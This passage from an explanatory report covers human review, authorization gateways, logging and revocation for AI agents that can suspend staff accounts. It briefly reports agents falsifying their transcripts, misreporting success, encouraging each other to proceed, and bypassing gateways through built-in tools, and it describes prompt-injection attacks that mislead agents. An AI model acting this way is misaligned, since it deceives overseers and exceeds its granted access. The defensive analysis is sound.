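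Replacing most approval prompts with a classifier leaves a different risk, which is that the classifier will miss some wrong actions. In an earlier test, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic says the classifier should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, which would surely include a system that can lock staff out of their accounts.

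A company could also withhold the agent's recommendation until the analyst has seen the evidence and recorded her own view. Green cites experiments in which people used algorithmic advice better when they made their own decision first. Results in medicine are less clear on whether the order matters. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial in which AI advice improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it served as a first or a second opinion. Forming her own view would probably take the analyst more than two minutes, so this design is realistic only at the high threshold.

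A clearer display can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions on 12 people. They measured its effects in Hedges' g, the difference between averages in standard deviations. People took less time to find errors (−0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). A company that measured only speed or user satisfaction would have judged the display successful.

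Adding a second reviewer is a common safeguard, but in the approval experiments by Hossain, Yan and Anthropic, each person decided alone. With the barest screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved 55% of unsafe requests. If two such reviewers made independent errors, both would approve about 30%. The real figure would probably be higher, because both would see the same incomplete description and tend to make the same mistakes. One reviewer with the full log approved 32.5% and needed about as much time as two reviewers with the bare screen. It therefore makes sense to improve the screen before adding a second reviewer.

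Anthropic's experiment shows that planted test cases, which are fake requests that a reviewer should refuse, can measure how many wrong actions people catch. Only the text of the prompt was fake, so nothing dangerous ran. A company would need many test cases, because if an analyst refused 10 of 20 planted suspensions, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes a related method of regularly sending people real cases that the system would otherwise have handled alone.

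It is less clear whether planted cases would make reviewers more careful. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, their success with hidden defects rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could also explain the increase. If these effects are real, reviewers need frequent reminders and prompt feedback.

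A company can easily measure how often analysts override the agent, but the rate is hard to interpret. If the agent proposed suspending all 180 accounts flagged at the high threshold, a perfect analyst would refuse about 100 of the suspensions (56%). She would refuse 99% at the low threshold, and perhaps 3% if the agent investigated well before asking. An analyst who refused 56% at random would match the perfect analyst's override rate at the high threshold but leave 45 of the 80 hijacked accounts open. The company therefore has to check a sample of both approvals and refusals against what happened, for example by asking the account holder whether the sign-in was hers.

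## What can limit, record and reverse an agent's actions?

A program outside the AI model can check every action an agent proposes and refuse those that break a rule, even if an attacker has misled the model. But it can apply only the rules that people have written, and a rule that lets the agent suspend ordinary staff accounts also lets it suspend the wrong person's account. An organisation therefore also needs to keep a reliable record of what the agent did, be able to cut off its access quickly, and prefer reversible actions.

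### How an outside check handles one suspension

The simplest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its instructions, such as "never suspend an administrator", but the model may not obey. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, with five runs of each, and counted a refusal only if the model never attempted the dangerous action. Among the 14 models that completed every scenario, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused half the attacks.

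Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* for checking each tool call after the agent has named a tool and specified its inputs, but before the call runs.

Suppose that at 02:47 the agent asks to suspend the payroll clerk's account. The request goes to a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the directory and applies a rule like this one:

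```
for each request (agent, person, action, target):
    agent is not in the registry                    -> refuse
    token is invalid, expired or revoked            -> refuse
    no rule lets both agent and person do this      -> refuse
    target is an administrator or another agent     -> refuse
    agents have suspended 5 accounts this hour      -> escalate
    no independent record points to a theft         -> escalate
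    otherwise                                       -> allow
    (in every case, log the decision and the reason)
```

The gateway works down the list and stops at the first line that applies. The token names the agent and the analyst it acts for, and the company's rules let both of them suspend ordinary staff accounts. The clerk is not an administrator, and agents have suspended only two accounts in the past hour. The gateway then queries the payroll system and finds that someone changed the clerk's bank details at 02:44, four minutes after the suspicious sign-in. It allows the request, and the directory suspends the account.

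Without that change of bank details, the gateway would have sent the case to the analyst. If the agent had asked to suspend the head of IT, the gateway would have refused and returned the reason, so the agent could alert someone instead.

The gateway queries the payroll system directly because the agent's account of the evidence might come from planted text. Similarly, *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires an agent to declare a purpose with each request and checks that the rules permit that purpose, but does not treat the declaration as proof of good intentions, because the model wrote it.

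The lines are ordered so that the gateway checks the rules for refusing an action before the rules for allowing it, and it refuses anything that no rule covers. *Progent*, a gateway discussed below, works the same way. A forgotten rule then causes an inconvenience, which somebody will report, rather than a security hole.

None of these controls help if the agent can bypass the gateway. When Kodathala tested two agent products with their built-in file and web tools still switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. One remedy is to store the directory's credential only in the gateway, so that requests by any other route fail.

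### Four families of control

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys research from 2024 to 2026 and sorts it into four families: policy specification, identity and delegation, action enforcement, and information-flow control. The gateway handles action enforcement, but it relies on policy specification for its rules, on identity and delegation to establish who is making a request, and on information-flow control to govern what happens to data afterwards.

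Policy specification turns an organisation's intentions into rules that a program can check. Given the same facts, a rule always gives the same answer, and an auditor can read it in advance. The rule must still capture what the organisation meant. A program can't check "Suspend accounts only when theft is likely" until somebody decides which records count as evidence of theft. Some systems save work by having a model derive the rules from policy documents or from the user's task, but the model may omit an exception. Rules can also conflict. AgentCap includes an analyser that looks for dangerous combinations of permissions and for legitimate tasks that the rules make impossible. In its developers' own banking policy, it found a permission that no agent could obtain.

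Even a very narrow rule can grant too much, because the permissions a task needs depend on how the agent does it. To find out whether the clerk is travelling, the agent could search her mailbox or look at the leave calendar. If it plans to search the mailbox, the narrowest permission for that plan still exposes her correspondence. Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent compare the plans π that would do the job well enough. It should then choose one whose required permissions A(π) fit within the permissions G that it already has:

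```
A(π) ⊆ G
```

It would ask for more access only if no such plan exists. Someone still has to decide whether the leave calendar is good enough evidence.

Identity and delegation controls let a service tell who is acting for whom, and they prevent an agent from passing on more access than it holds. They depend on every service verifying the tokens and on somebody tracking what the agents have already done. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a person authorises an agent to make one purchase. The agent passes the task to two purchasing agents, each limited to one item, and together they buy two. The limit of five suspensions an hour would fail in the same way if four agents each counted only their own, because together they could suspend 20 people an hour. The agents need a shared counter, and the gateway must check it and reserve one of the five suspensions in a single step. Otherwise two agents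 can both take the last one.

A limit set in one system can also be missing from the next. The company's policy may allow the agent to suspend only ordinary staff, and only with evidence of theft, while the token just contains `accounts:suspend`. A directory that relied on the token alone could verify it correctly and still carry out a suspension that the policy forbids. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, even if circumstances change. They would therefore check the agent's identity and delegated authority again at each request.

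Action enforcement blocks a forbidden call before it takes effect if every call passes through the check and the check correctly interprets what the call does. The check must examine the call's inputs as well as the tool's name. *ToolFence* (2026) reports a test in which a check of the name alone stopped 31 of 285 unauthorised requests. The other 254 used a permitted tool with inputs that the task did not justify. For the suspension agent, the most important input is whose account it tries to suspend.

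Side effects are harder to check. Marking a user as compromised can lock her out, but a gateway might treat the action as a harmless change of label. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which list everything a tool may read, send or change. Someone would have to revise the list whenever the tool changed, and an outside supplier may change a tool without announcing it.

Information-flow control tracks data after the agent has read it. It can keep the sign-in log from reaching an outside address, or prevent text in an email from determining which account the agent suspends. AgentCap applies this to payments. It blocks a payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted material, such as a note on a transaction, but the payment can go ahead if the user also named the recipient.

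This depends on labels that show where each piece of data came from and how far to trust it. The labels have to be correct and stay attached to the data through every summary and handover. An agent that condenses ten emails into a paragraph can easily lose track of who wrote what. Restricting a source to short answers doesn't solve the problem. Zhou and Zhang describe a workflow in which a source may answer only "yes" or "no" to whether a draft is approved for release. One "yes" from a source with no authority to approve the release is enough to send confidential data outside the company.

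Strict labels also block useful information. A colleague's help-desk ticket about a stolen account is untrusted text, but it may be the only place where the account's name appears.

### How much security the checks add, and what they cost

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a gateway whose rules are written by a model for each task and updated as the agent learns more. Planted text could mislead that model too, so a solver (a program that settles logical questions by proof) compares the calls allowed by the old and new rules. If the new rules allow nothing that the old rules forbid, the update takes effect at once. Any other update needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of updates needed approval, so a reviewer would see far fewer approval requests than if she had to approve each action.

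AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Shi and colleagues measured how often those attacks succeeded. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports how many of the user's own tasks the agent still completed in Progent's revised evaluation. In July 2026, Kodathala ran a smaller test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 combinations of task and attack for each model and defence.

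| Gateway | Model | Successful attacks, without → with gateway | Tasks completed when not attacked | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% | 54.0% → 61.3% |
| aiAuthZ | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% | 60% → 40% |
| aiAuthZ | Fable 5 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% | 0% → 0% |

When there was no attack, the agent completed about three fewer tasks in every hundred with Progent than without it. Under attack, it completed more tasks with Progent, probably because it returned to the user's request when Progent refused a call. The attack figures come from a deliberately lax setting in which the system approved every expansion of the rules. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. On ASB, a similar benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining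 successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and Shi and colleagues think a person would also struggle to tell them apart.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist these attacks better without added protection. With Claude Sonnet 4, attack success on AgentDojo was 6.8% without Progent and 0.5% with it. In Kodathala's test, no attack succeeded against either model even without a gateway, so the gateway's only effect on the results was to reduce usefulness. The models attempted seven calls that the attacker wanted, including two password changes, and the gateway blocked all seven. But it allowed payments only to known payees, so it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new one. Blocking that one payment lowered the completion rate by 20 percentage points, which suggests that the test had only five such tasks. The test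 shows what kind of work a strict rule can block, but it is far too small to estimate how often this happens.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report that no attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo or another benchmark, InjecAgent, though they ran each test once. The developers tested their own system, as was the case with Progent and aiAuthZ.

An attack can also succeed without breaking any rule. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. If a thief planted false evidence against an innocent employee, the attack would fall into this category, because the agent is allowed to suspend her. Kodathala points out that a series of permitted calls can add up to a result nobody wanted. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, list limiting such accumulation among the main unsolved problems. The cap of five suspensions an hour is a crude limit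 of this kind, because it protects the next 35 people only after five have been suspended.

### Keeping permissions small

The gateway can replace the agent's standing permission to suspend accounts with a new permission for each approved request. In a sample AgentCap policy, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. A similar permission in the clerk's case would cover only her account and would be useless to an attacker who stole it a minute later. The gateway would have to issue the permission after any human approval, since an analyst can rarely read a case in 30 seconds.

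AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default. Each refused or abnormal call multiplies the score by 0.7, so three in a row reduce it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. The agent loses write access after the second and all access after the third. The score recovers slowly, because each normal call closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. An agent at 0.56 needs 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8. This contains a hijacked agent quickly, but an attacker might also exploit it by sending emails that trick the suspension agent into making three forbidden requests. The agent would then lose all access just before the attacker used a stolen password.

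Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no single agent can complete it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest separate roles for planning, reading and acting. One agent could then search the clerk's mailbox and another could suspend accounts, with neither able to do both. An instruction to suspend an account, hidden in an email, would reach only the agent that cannot carry it out. One agent could still pass a false conclusion to the other, so the gateway should keep checking the evidence itself.

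The agencies also recommend requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and adding human approval when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents is weak evidence if they share a model and read the same records. In the Hugging Face incident, agents encouraged one another to go ahead.

A registry lists the agents that an organisation has approved, with the roles and keys of each. The agencies advise refusing any agent or key that is not on the list, and regularly comparing the list with the agents that are running. The comparison can reveal an unregistered agent, or a working key for an agent that stopped months ago. Each entry should also name the agent's owner, as Microsoft's sponsor role does. Otherwise, an administrator may leave an unfamiliar agent running for fear of breaking something.

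The ban on agents changing their own privileges is hard to enforce because an agent that can't edit its own role might still add itself to a group, change a rule that applies to the group, or start a second agent with broader access. The agencies therefore want delegations to carry an expiry time and a record of who granted them. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Kodathala's gateway stores its rules on a machine for which the agent has no credentials, so the agent can't read or rewrite them. Progent's solver detects any attempt to widen the rules it manages, but it wouldn't detect someone adding the agent to a powerful group in the directory, so the company would have to forbid that in the directory as well.

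### What a useful log entry contains

A log entry should let someone who was not there reconstruct what happened and challenge it. For the clerk's suspension, the gateway might write the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | analyst-31, for whom the agent was acting |
| Agent | containment-agent-7, with the versions of its model and instructions |
| Authority | Token ID, expiring 02:56; suspension rule, version 3 |
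| Inputs | Sign-in record from 02:40; bank-details change from 02:44 |
| Action | Suspend the payroll clerk's account; requested 02:47:10 |
| Result | Allowed; directory confirmed suspension at 02:47:11; account was active before |
| Approval | None required by the suspension rule, version 3 |

If the gateway had escalated the case, the last field would list the analyst who approved it, the evidence she saw and how long she took. The version numbers matter because someone may have changed the rule or the model by the time the clerk complains. The result should come from the directory, since an agent may report that an action succeeded when it didn't. An administrator can use the account's earlier state to see what to restore.

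The log should also include refusals, because a series of refused requests may be the first sign that somebody is steering the agent. AgentCap creates the log record in the same step as the decision, because a separate logging step can fail or record the decision incorrectly.

Surapani and colleagues want each of an agent's consequential actions to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

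Agents must not be able to edit the log, because an agent that can suspend an account and delete the record can leave the clerk locked out with no explanation. An attacker who controls the agent could do the same deliberately. METR found falsified passages in agents' transcripts, which suggests that tampering can happen even without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise holding any request to delete log records until a person has reviewed it.

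Kodathala's gateway also makes tampering visible. It calculates a fingerprint for each entry from the entry's contents, its number n, and the fingerprint before it:

```
fingerprint(n) = H(fingerprint(n − 1), n, entry(n))
```

H is a standard function that produces a completely different result if one character changes, so anyone who alters the clerk's entry breaks its link to the next one. A person with full control of the database could recalculate the whole chain, so the company needs to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint outside the database. The chain also can't reveal an entry that was false from the start, or an action that bypassed the gateway and left no entry.

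The log is itself sensitive because it collects evidence about employees in one place. Kodathala's design encrypts the contents and can later erase them, while keeping proof that a decision took place and of its outcome.

Even a complete and accurate log may not show why the agent acted. Anyone can read the rule and check it against the facts in the clerk's entry to see why the gateway allowed the suspension, but the entry doesn't show why the agent proposed a suspension instead of a password reset. The log could include the agent's own explanation, but that would come from the same model and may be wrong. Rerunning the case may not reproduce the decision.

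The problem grows when several agents share a task. In a scenario from the agencies' guide, agents for planning, retrieval and execution jointly approve an incorrect payment. Each agent does a small part, the logs are in separate places, and nobody can work out which step caused the error. Recording more doesn't necessarily help, because long chains of reasoning produce enormous, mostly repetitive logs.

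The company can answer the clerk's complaint without knowing what happened inside the model. A person can review the recorded evidence, decide afresh whether it justified a suspension, and correct the outcome if it did not.

### How long a revoked agent can keep acting

Revoking an agent's access does not always stop it at once. Suppose an agent makes 10 calls a minute with a token that lasts 60 minutes, and its owner revokes the token after 5 minutes. A service that checks only the expiry time will accept the token for another 55 minutes:

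```
further calls = calls per minute × minutes left = 10 × (60 − 5) = 550
```

If one call in ten suspends an account, that is 55 more suspensions after the owner thought the agent had stopped. The ten-minute token in the clerk's case would limit the same agent to 50 further calls. There are several ways to shorten the delay:

| What the services do | Longest delay | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
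| Check only the expiry of a 60-minute token | 55 minutes | 550 |
| Check only the expiry of 5-minute tokens | 5 minutes | 50 |
| Receive a revocation signal within 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 5 |
| Check for revocation on every call | None | 0 |

If tokens expire after 5 minutes, the agent has to request new ones regularly, and the authorisation server refuses once the owner has revoked the agent's access. With a shared revocation signal, the server immediately sends every connected service a message to stop accepting the token. A service that misses the message will accept the token until it expires, so the signal works best with short token lifetimes.

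Checking every call is the strictest method, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central decision point that verifies each request. The check can be fast. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds for a decision made inside the gateway, and cites a median of 53 milliseconds for a system that consults a cloud registry. At 10 calls a minute, even the slower system adds about half a second a minute. The bigger problem is dependence on one service. If it fails during an attack, the company has to choose between stopping its suspension agent and letting the agent act unchecked. Saving earlier decisions for a minute would cover a brief failure, but would also let a revoked agent make up to 10 more calls.

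Revoking an agent's access also has to revoke any access it passed to other agents. AgentCap checks every link in the chain of delegation each time an agent uses a permission, so revoking the suspension agent's permission also disables the permissions it passed on.

These methods shorten only the time between the decision to revoke and its effect. The agent in the example had already made 50 calls in its first five minutes. In the Drift and Vercel breaches, thieves used stolen tokens for days or weeks before anyone acted, and even instant revocation would not have shortened that delay.

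### Undoing what an agent has done

Whether an owner can still stop a request depends on how far it has got. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel requests it has already submitted. Suppose the agent sends the directory a request to suspend the clerk's account, and the connection fails before a reply arrives. Revocation will stop the agent from trying again, but somebody has to check the directory to find out whether the first attempt worked.

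A delayed retry can undo a correction. If an administrator restores the clerk's account at 09:00 and a retry of the lockout arrives at 09:01, the directory will lock her out again. The directory can recognise and ignore the repeat if each operation has its own identifier, which stays the same across attempts. This works well for ordinary software, which retries predictably. An agent may instead change its plan after a failure and try to reset her password, which the directory would treat as a new operation.

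A suspension is one of the easier actions to reverse, because the account and its contents remain in place. Deleting the account would also lock out the thief but might destroy the clerk's files, so an agent should have permission to suspend accounts but not to delete them. The company could also make the agent's suspensions lapse after a few hours unless a person confirms them. This would limit the harm to people suspended by mistake, though it would let a real thief back in if nobody reviewed the case in time.

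Even a reversible action can have lasting consequences. If the clerk was due to submit the payroll at 08:00, restoring her account at 09:00 doesn't undo the missed submission. The company can compensate with an emergency payment run, but some staff may already have missed a rent payment.

Disclosure can't be reversed. If the agent emails the clerk's sign-in history to the wrong address, the company can revoke the agent's access and ask the recipient to delete the message, but it can't make the recipient forget where she was. A stolen password is useless once the company resets it, but the clerk's travel history and typing rhythm can't be replaced, so a leak of behavioural data can do more lasting harm than a leak of passwords.

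An organisation with limited time for human approval should therefore spend more of it on requests to send data out than on routine suspensions. These requests can look minor, but Zhou and Zhang point out that using a hosted service to process records discloses them to that service. An agent that sends the clerk's mailbox to an outside company for analysis has disclosed her correspondence, even if it then concludes that nobody stole her account.

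## Do rules and organisations keep pace with deployment?

Most organisations and rules have fallen behind the use of AI agents. In a mid-2026 survey, fewer than half of security executives said they knew where their agents were. Governments have published voluntary guidance on agents, and the European Union has postponed its main requirements for human oversight until December 2027. EU data-protection law already restricts automated decisions, but only those with serious effects on people.

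Keeping pace with the agent that can suspend the payroll clerk's account would mean five things. The company would keep the agent on a list, name a person who answers for it, limit its permissions to little more than its task needs, and regularly check both its permissions and its actions. A law would let the clerk or a regulator hold the company to these measures. A company can do the first four by itself, as Dayos largely did with its help-desk agent, but the clerk then depends on her employer's goodwill.

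### What security executives report

Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 306 chief information security officers (CISOs) and other senior security executives, completed in June. Okta asked them how far they agreed with three statements: "I know where my agents are", "I know what my agents can connect to" and "I know what my agents can do". Between 45% and 47% agreed with each one, and fewer than 30% agreed strongly. Other answers bear on the remaining tests:

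| Test | What the executives reported |
|---|---|
| Inventoried | 47% are confident they can identify all their agents |
| Owned | 20% leave each agent to the team that deployed it, case by case; 6% have no consistent approach |
| Limited | 21% use shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions |
| Reviewed | 81% are concerned that nobody properly reviews excessive access |
| Revocable | 26% can revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes; 5% cannot identify or stop one at all |

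The answers about shared credentials are more informative than those about concern over unreviewed access. An executive can check whether the company's agents use shared credentials, whereas concern is a feeling that careful executives may have more of than careless ones.

Okta also overinterprets agreement with the statement "I know what my agents can do", presenting it as confidence in authorising individual tool calls based on their context and intent. An executive may know that an agent can suspend accounts but have no way to judge each suspension as it happens. Probably fewer than 45% of companies can control individual tool calls in this way.

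The sample is also uneven across countries. A third of the executives work in the UK and a quarter in Japan, while only 14.1%, or about 43 people, work in the US. Okta reports that 12% of the US group, or about five people, feel fully aligned with their board on acceptable AI risk. Germany and Canada contributed about 26 executives each, so comparisons between countries mean little.

In the report, Okta recommends its own product for managing agents. A 2026 survey of 228 professionals has a similar conflict of interest, because the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran it with Aembit, which sells access management for software and agents. Sponsors can influence a survey without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline. Even in a random sample, the margin of error for a result of 50% would be about 5.6 percentage points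 with 306 people and 6.5 with 228.

Okta bases its advice to buyers on a comparison of organisations at different levels of maturity, as rated by their own executives. Half of the "advanced" organisations could revoke an agent's access within minutes, compared with 26% overall. Among "reactive" organisations, which were only starting to discover their agents, 18% could not identify or stop a rogue agent. Okta concludes that better governance leads to faster containment.

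This is partly circular, because Okta's definition of "advanced" already includes automated, real-time access controls. More surprisingly, only half of these organisations could revoke access within minutes. If an agent suspends one account a minute, a two-hour delay allows 120 more suspensions.

### From worry to measured exposure

Of the executives who were fully confident they knew where their agents were, about 80% were still highly concerned about excessive access. German executives were the most confident in their oversight, but 58% of them rated their organisations at one of the two lowest maturity levels. These figures don't measure how many agents have permissions they don't need.

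Executives also can't report agents they don't know about. In Okta's survey, 68% saw at least some unsanctioned use of AI. The other 32% may have had no unsanctioned use, or may not have looked for it.

A company could measure the problem by searching for its agents in two ways. Suppose a scan of sign-in logs finds 60 agents, a survey of staff finds 50, and 30 appear in both. The scan found 30 of the 50 agents that staff reported, or 60%. If the two searches are independent, the scan's 60 agents are therefore about 60% of the total:

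```
estimated total = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100
found by either search = 60 + 50 − 30 = 80
still unknown ≈ 20
```

The real number would be higher if both searches tend to miss the same agents, such as those that work through a person's browser session. The company could also count how many of its agents' permissions went unused in the past month, and rehearse revoking an agent's access to see how long its calls keep succeeding. These results would be more useful to a board than a score for confidence.

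There is little independent data that covers many organisations. The best source without a product to sell is probably NIST, which invited public comments on agent identity. Its August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, which draws on those comments, says it has quickly become common for people to give agents their own passwords. The post also describes long-lived keys left unprotected in configuration files and logs, and agents that run under a user's local account with all of that user's access.

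This supports the vendors' general picture, but NIST gives no percentages, and people with a problem to report or a product to sell are more likely to comment. The Drift theft is a rare case with a count of exposed organisations, though it concerns one product and stolen tokens rather than agents' decisions. Together, these sources show that poor control is common enough to cause serious incidents, but not whether it affects a fifth of companies or four fifths.

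### NIST's unfinished programme

NIST's work on agent identity began with the February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which consists mostly of questions. NIST asked how to establish least privilege for an unpredictable agent, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how agents can keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. It also asked about combined data. An analyst may be allowed to see a clerk's sign-ins, leave dates and bank-detail changes separately, but an agent that merges them produces a profile that the analyst perhaps should not see.

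The paper limited the proposed project to agents inside an organisation, which can control both the agents and the systems they use. It deferred work on external agents from untrusted sources. Comments closed on 2 April, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses.

The August post recommends several existing techniques. One is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which a program proves with each request that it holds a private key, so a thief can't use a copied token without the key. This might have limited the Drift theft, unless the intruder could also reach the keys. Another is Rich Authorization Requests, which let an agent ask for precise permissions. A token could let the agent suspend only the clerk's account, instead of granting the broader `accounts:suspend` permission.

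NIST is wary of relying heavily on human approval because of approval fatigue. It also warns about elicitation, a feature of the Model Context Protocol that lets an agent ask its user for more information. An agent could use it to ask for a password and then impersonate the user. Under the protocol's rules, agents should not request sensitive information this way, but a user who answers such requests all day may not notice one that breaks the rule.

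NIST then published ten principles on its blog on 27 October, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. People should intervene when the risks increase, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to attempt, as the gateway in the clerk's case does. They now cover consumer agents too.

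Few security engineers would dispute these principles. Requiring minimal access leaves open the harder question from February of how to keep it minimal when nobody can predict what the agent will need. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| February | Concept paper on agent identity | Draft, with questions for comment |
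| August | Post on poor identity practices | Explanation and advice |
| September | Guidelines on protecting access tokens | Final guidance, not specific to agents |
| October | Ten tenets for agent identity | Principles for future work |
| No date given | Practice guide with tested examples | Planned |

NIST (2026) announced the token guidelines on 15 September. The practice guide would be the most useful to a company, because engineers at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) would build working examples from commercial products. But NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's own page, still describes a "potential" project that is collecting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US federal agencies to use for AI.)

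None of these documents binds private companies, though a customer could write them into a contract. Vendors are already making the choices that NIST is studying. Microsoft and Auth0, for example, identify agents in their tokens in different ways. By the time the practice guide appears, companies may have spent years building on formats that don't match.

### The advice of six cyber agencies

The guide that the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners published in May 2026 is broader than NIST's work. It sorts the risks of agents into five groups:

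| Risk group | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its identity |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the agent up insecurely, for example by checking permissions only at start-up |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or an attacker manipulates it |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools |
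| Accountability | Nobody can establish which step or person caused a harmful action |

Structural risk is the hardest to detect by inspecting one agent. In the agencies' scenario, a small coordination flaw makes several agents keep revising their plans and passing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false results, which others accept. Under these conditions, an agent picks a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system and gains access to sensitive data. Testing each agent separately might not reveal any of these problems, so the agencies recommend analysing the whole system, including the people in it.

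Many of the guide's controls, such as limited permissions, strong authentication and separate environments, also apply to ordinary software. The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security programmes. For agents, they recommend starting with little access and autonomy, increasing both only when evaluations support it, and reducing them after failures. An uncertain agent should stop and refer the case to a person. Organisations should also write down what an agent must not do, such as contacting outsiders, which the UK's AI Security Institute had not prohibited in its tests.

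The agencies want a company to decide in advance who bears legal responsibility and who owns the risk. They also recommend practising the response to a compromised agent and keeping an earlier version that staff can restore. A large bank could probably do most of this, but a company with two security staff would struggle. The guide's lists are long, and the agencies don't say which measures to drop first.

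In the guide, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Their main argument is that nobody can yet test agents well enough. They say current evaluation methods can miss critical problems, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". Until methods and standards mature, they would put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent or could simply be dropped.

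### Actual use and the case for speed

Taken literally, the advice rules out much of what vendors now sell. Microsoft's risk agent, for example, handles sensitive sign-in histories, and the Dayos agent resets passwords on its own. Even NIST's concept paper lists security agents among its possible use cases.

Some companies are also testing agents on work that is clearly not low-risk. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* describes a trial by Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone in which AI reads contracts and turns them into network access policies. A Vodafone manager says an agent can finish within a day what would typically take an engineer several weeks, but this claim comes from a participant in the trial and is weak evidence about routine operation. Before a policy takes effect, the companies run it without enforcing it, require a person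 to approve high-risk identity changes, and feed the AI conflicting or incomplete data to find its weaknesses. They then introduce the policy gradually. The trial departs from the agencies' advice on which tasks to choose but follows much of their advice on controls.

The strongest reason to let an agent act on security settings is that attackers act quickly. In the clerk's case, somebody changed her bank details four minutes after the suspicious sign-in. At the high threshold, five analysts would have about 13 minutes for each alert, so a careful review could easily finish too late.

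But speed alone doesn't justify an agent, because a fixed rule could block all 180 alerts a day at the high threshold within seconds. About 100 of those blocks would affect innocent people, and an agent is useful only if it can avoid most of those without letting thieves through. A company should therefore compare its agent with a fixed rule as well as with an analyst.

The agencies' guide leaves some room for this. It calls for classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and includes controls for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if every organisation kept to low-risk tasks. Asking an ordinary employee to sign in again could count as low-risk, while suspending her account would not, even though the data would be sensitive in both cases. Although the agencies use the word "only", their advice works better as a default that a company must justify departing from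 than as a ban.

The guide is general advice and creates no legal duty, but after a serious incident a court or an insurer might ask why a company ignored it.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by their intended use. It has no separate category for agents, so an agent and a classifier can fall under the same rules. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to uses it classifies as high-risk.

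Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

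Microsoft's preview risk agent, which nobody can pause during a run, would have difficulty with the last item if its use were high-risk.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider. An employer must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

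These conditions resemble those that Gaube and colleagues list for effective oversight, but the Act sets no maximum number of alerts per reviewer and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company whose analysts have 14 seconds per alert could say it had assigned trained people with authority, and a regulator would have to argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that pace. The duty on automation bias is also weak, because reviewers who know about the bias still show it.

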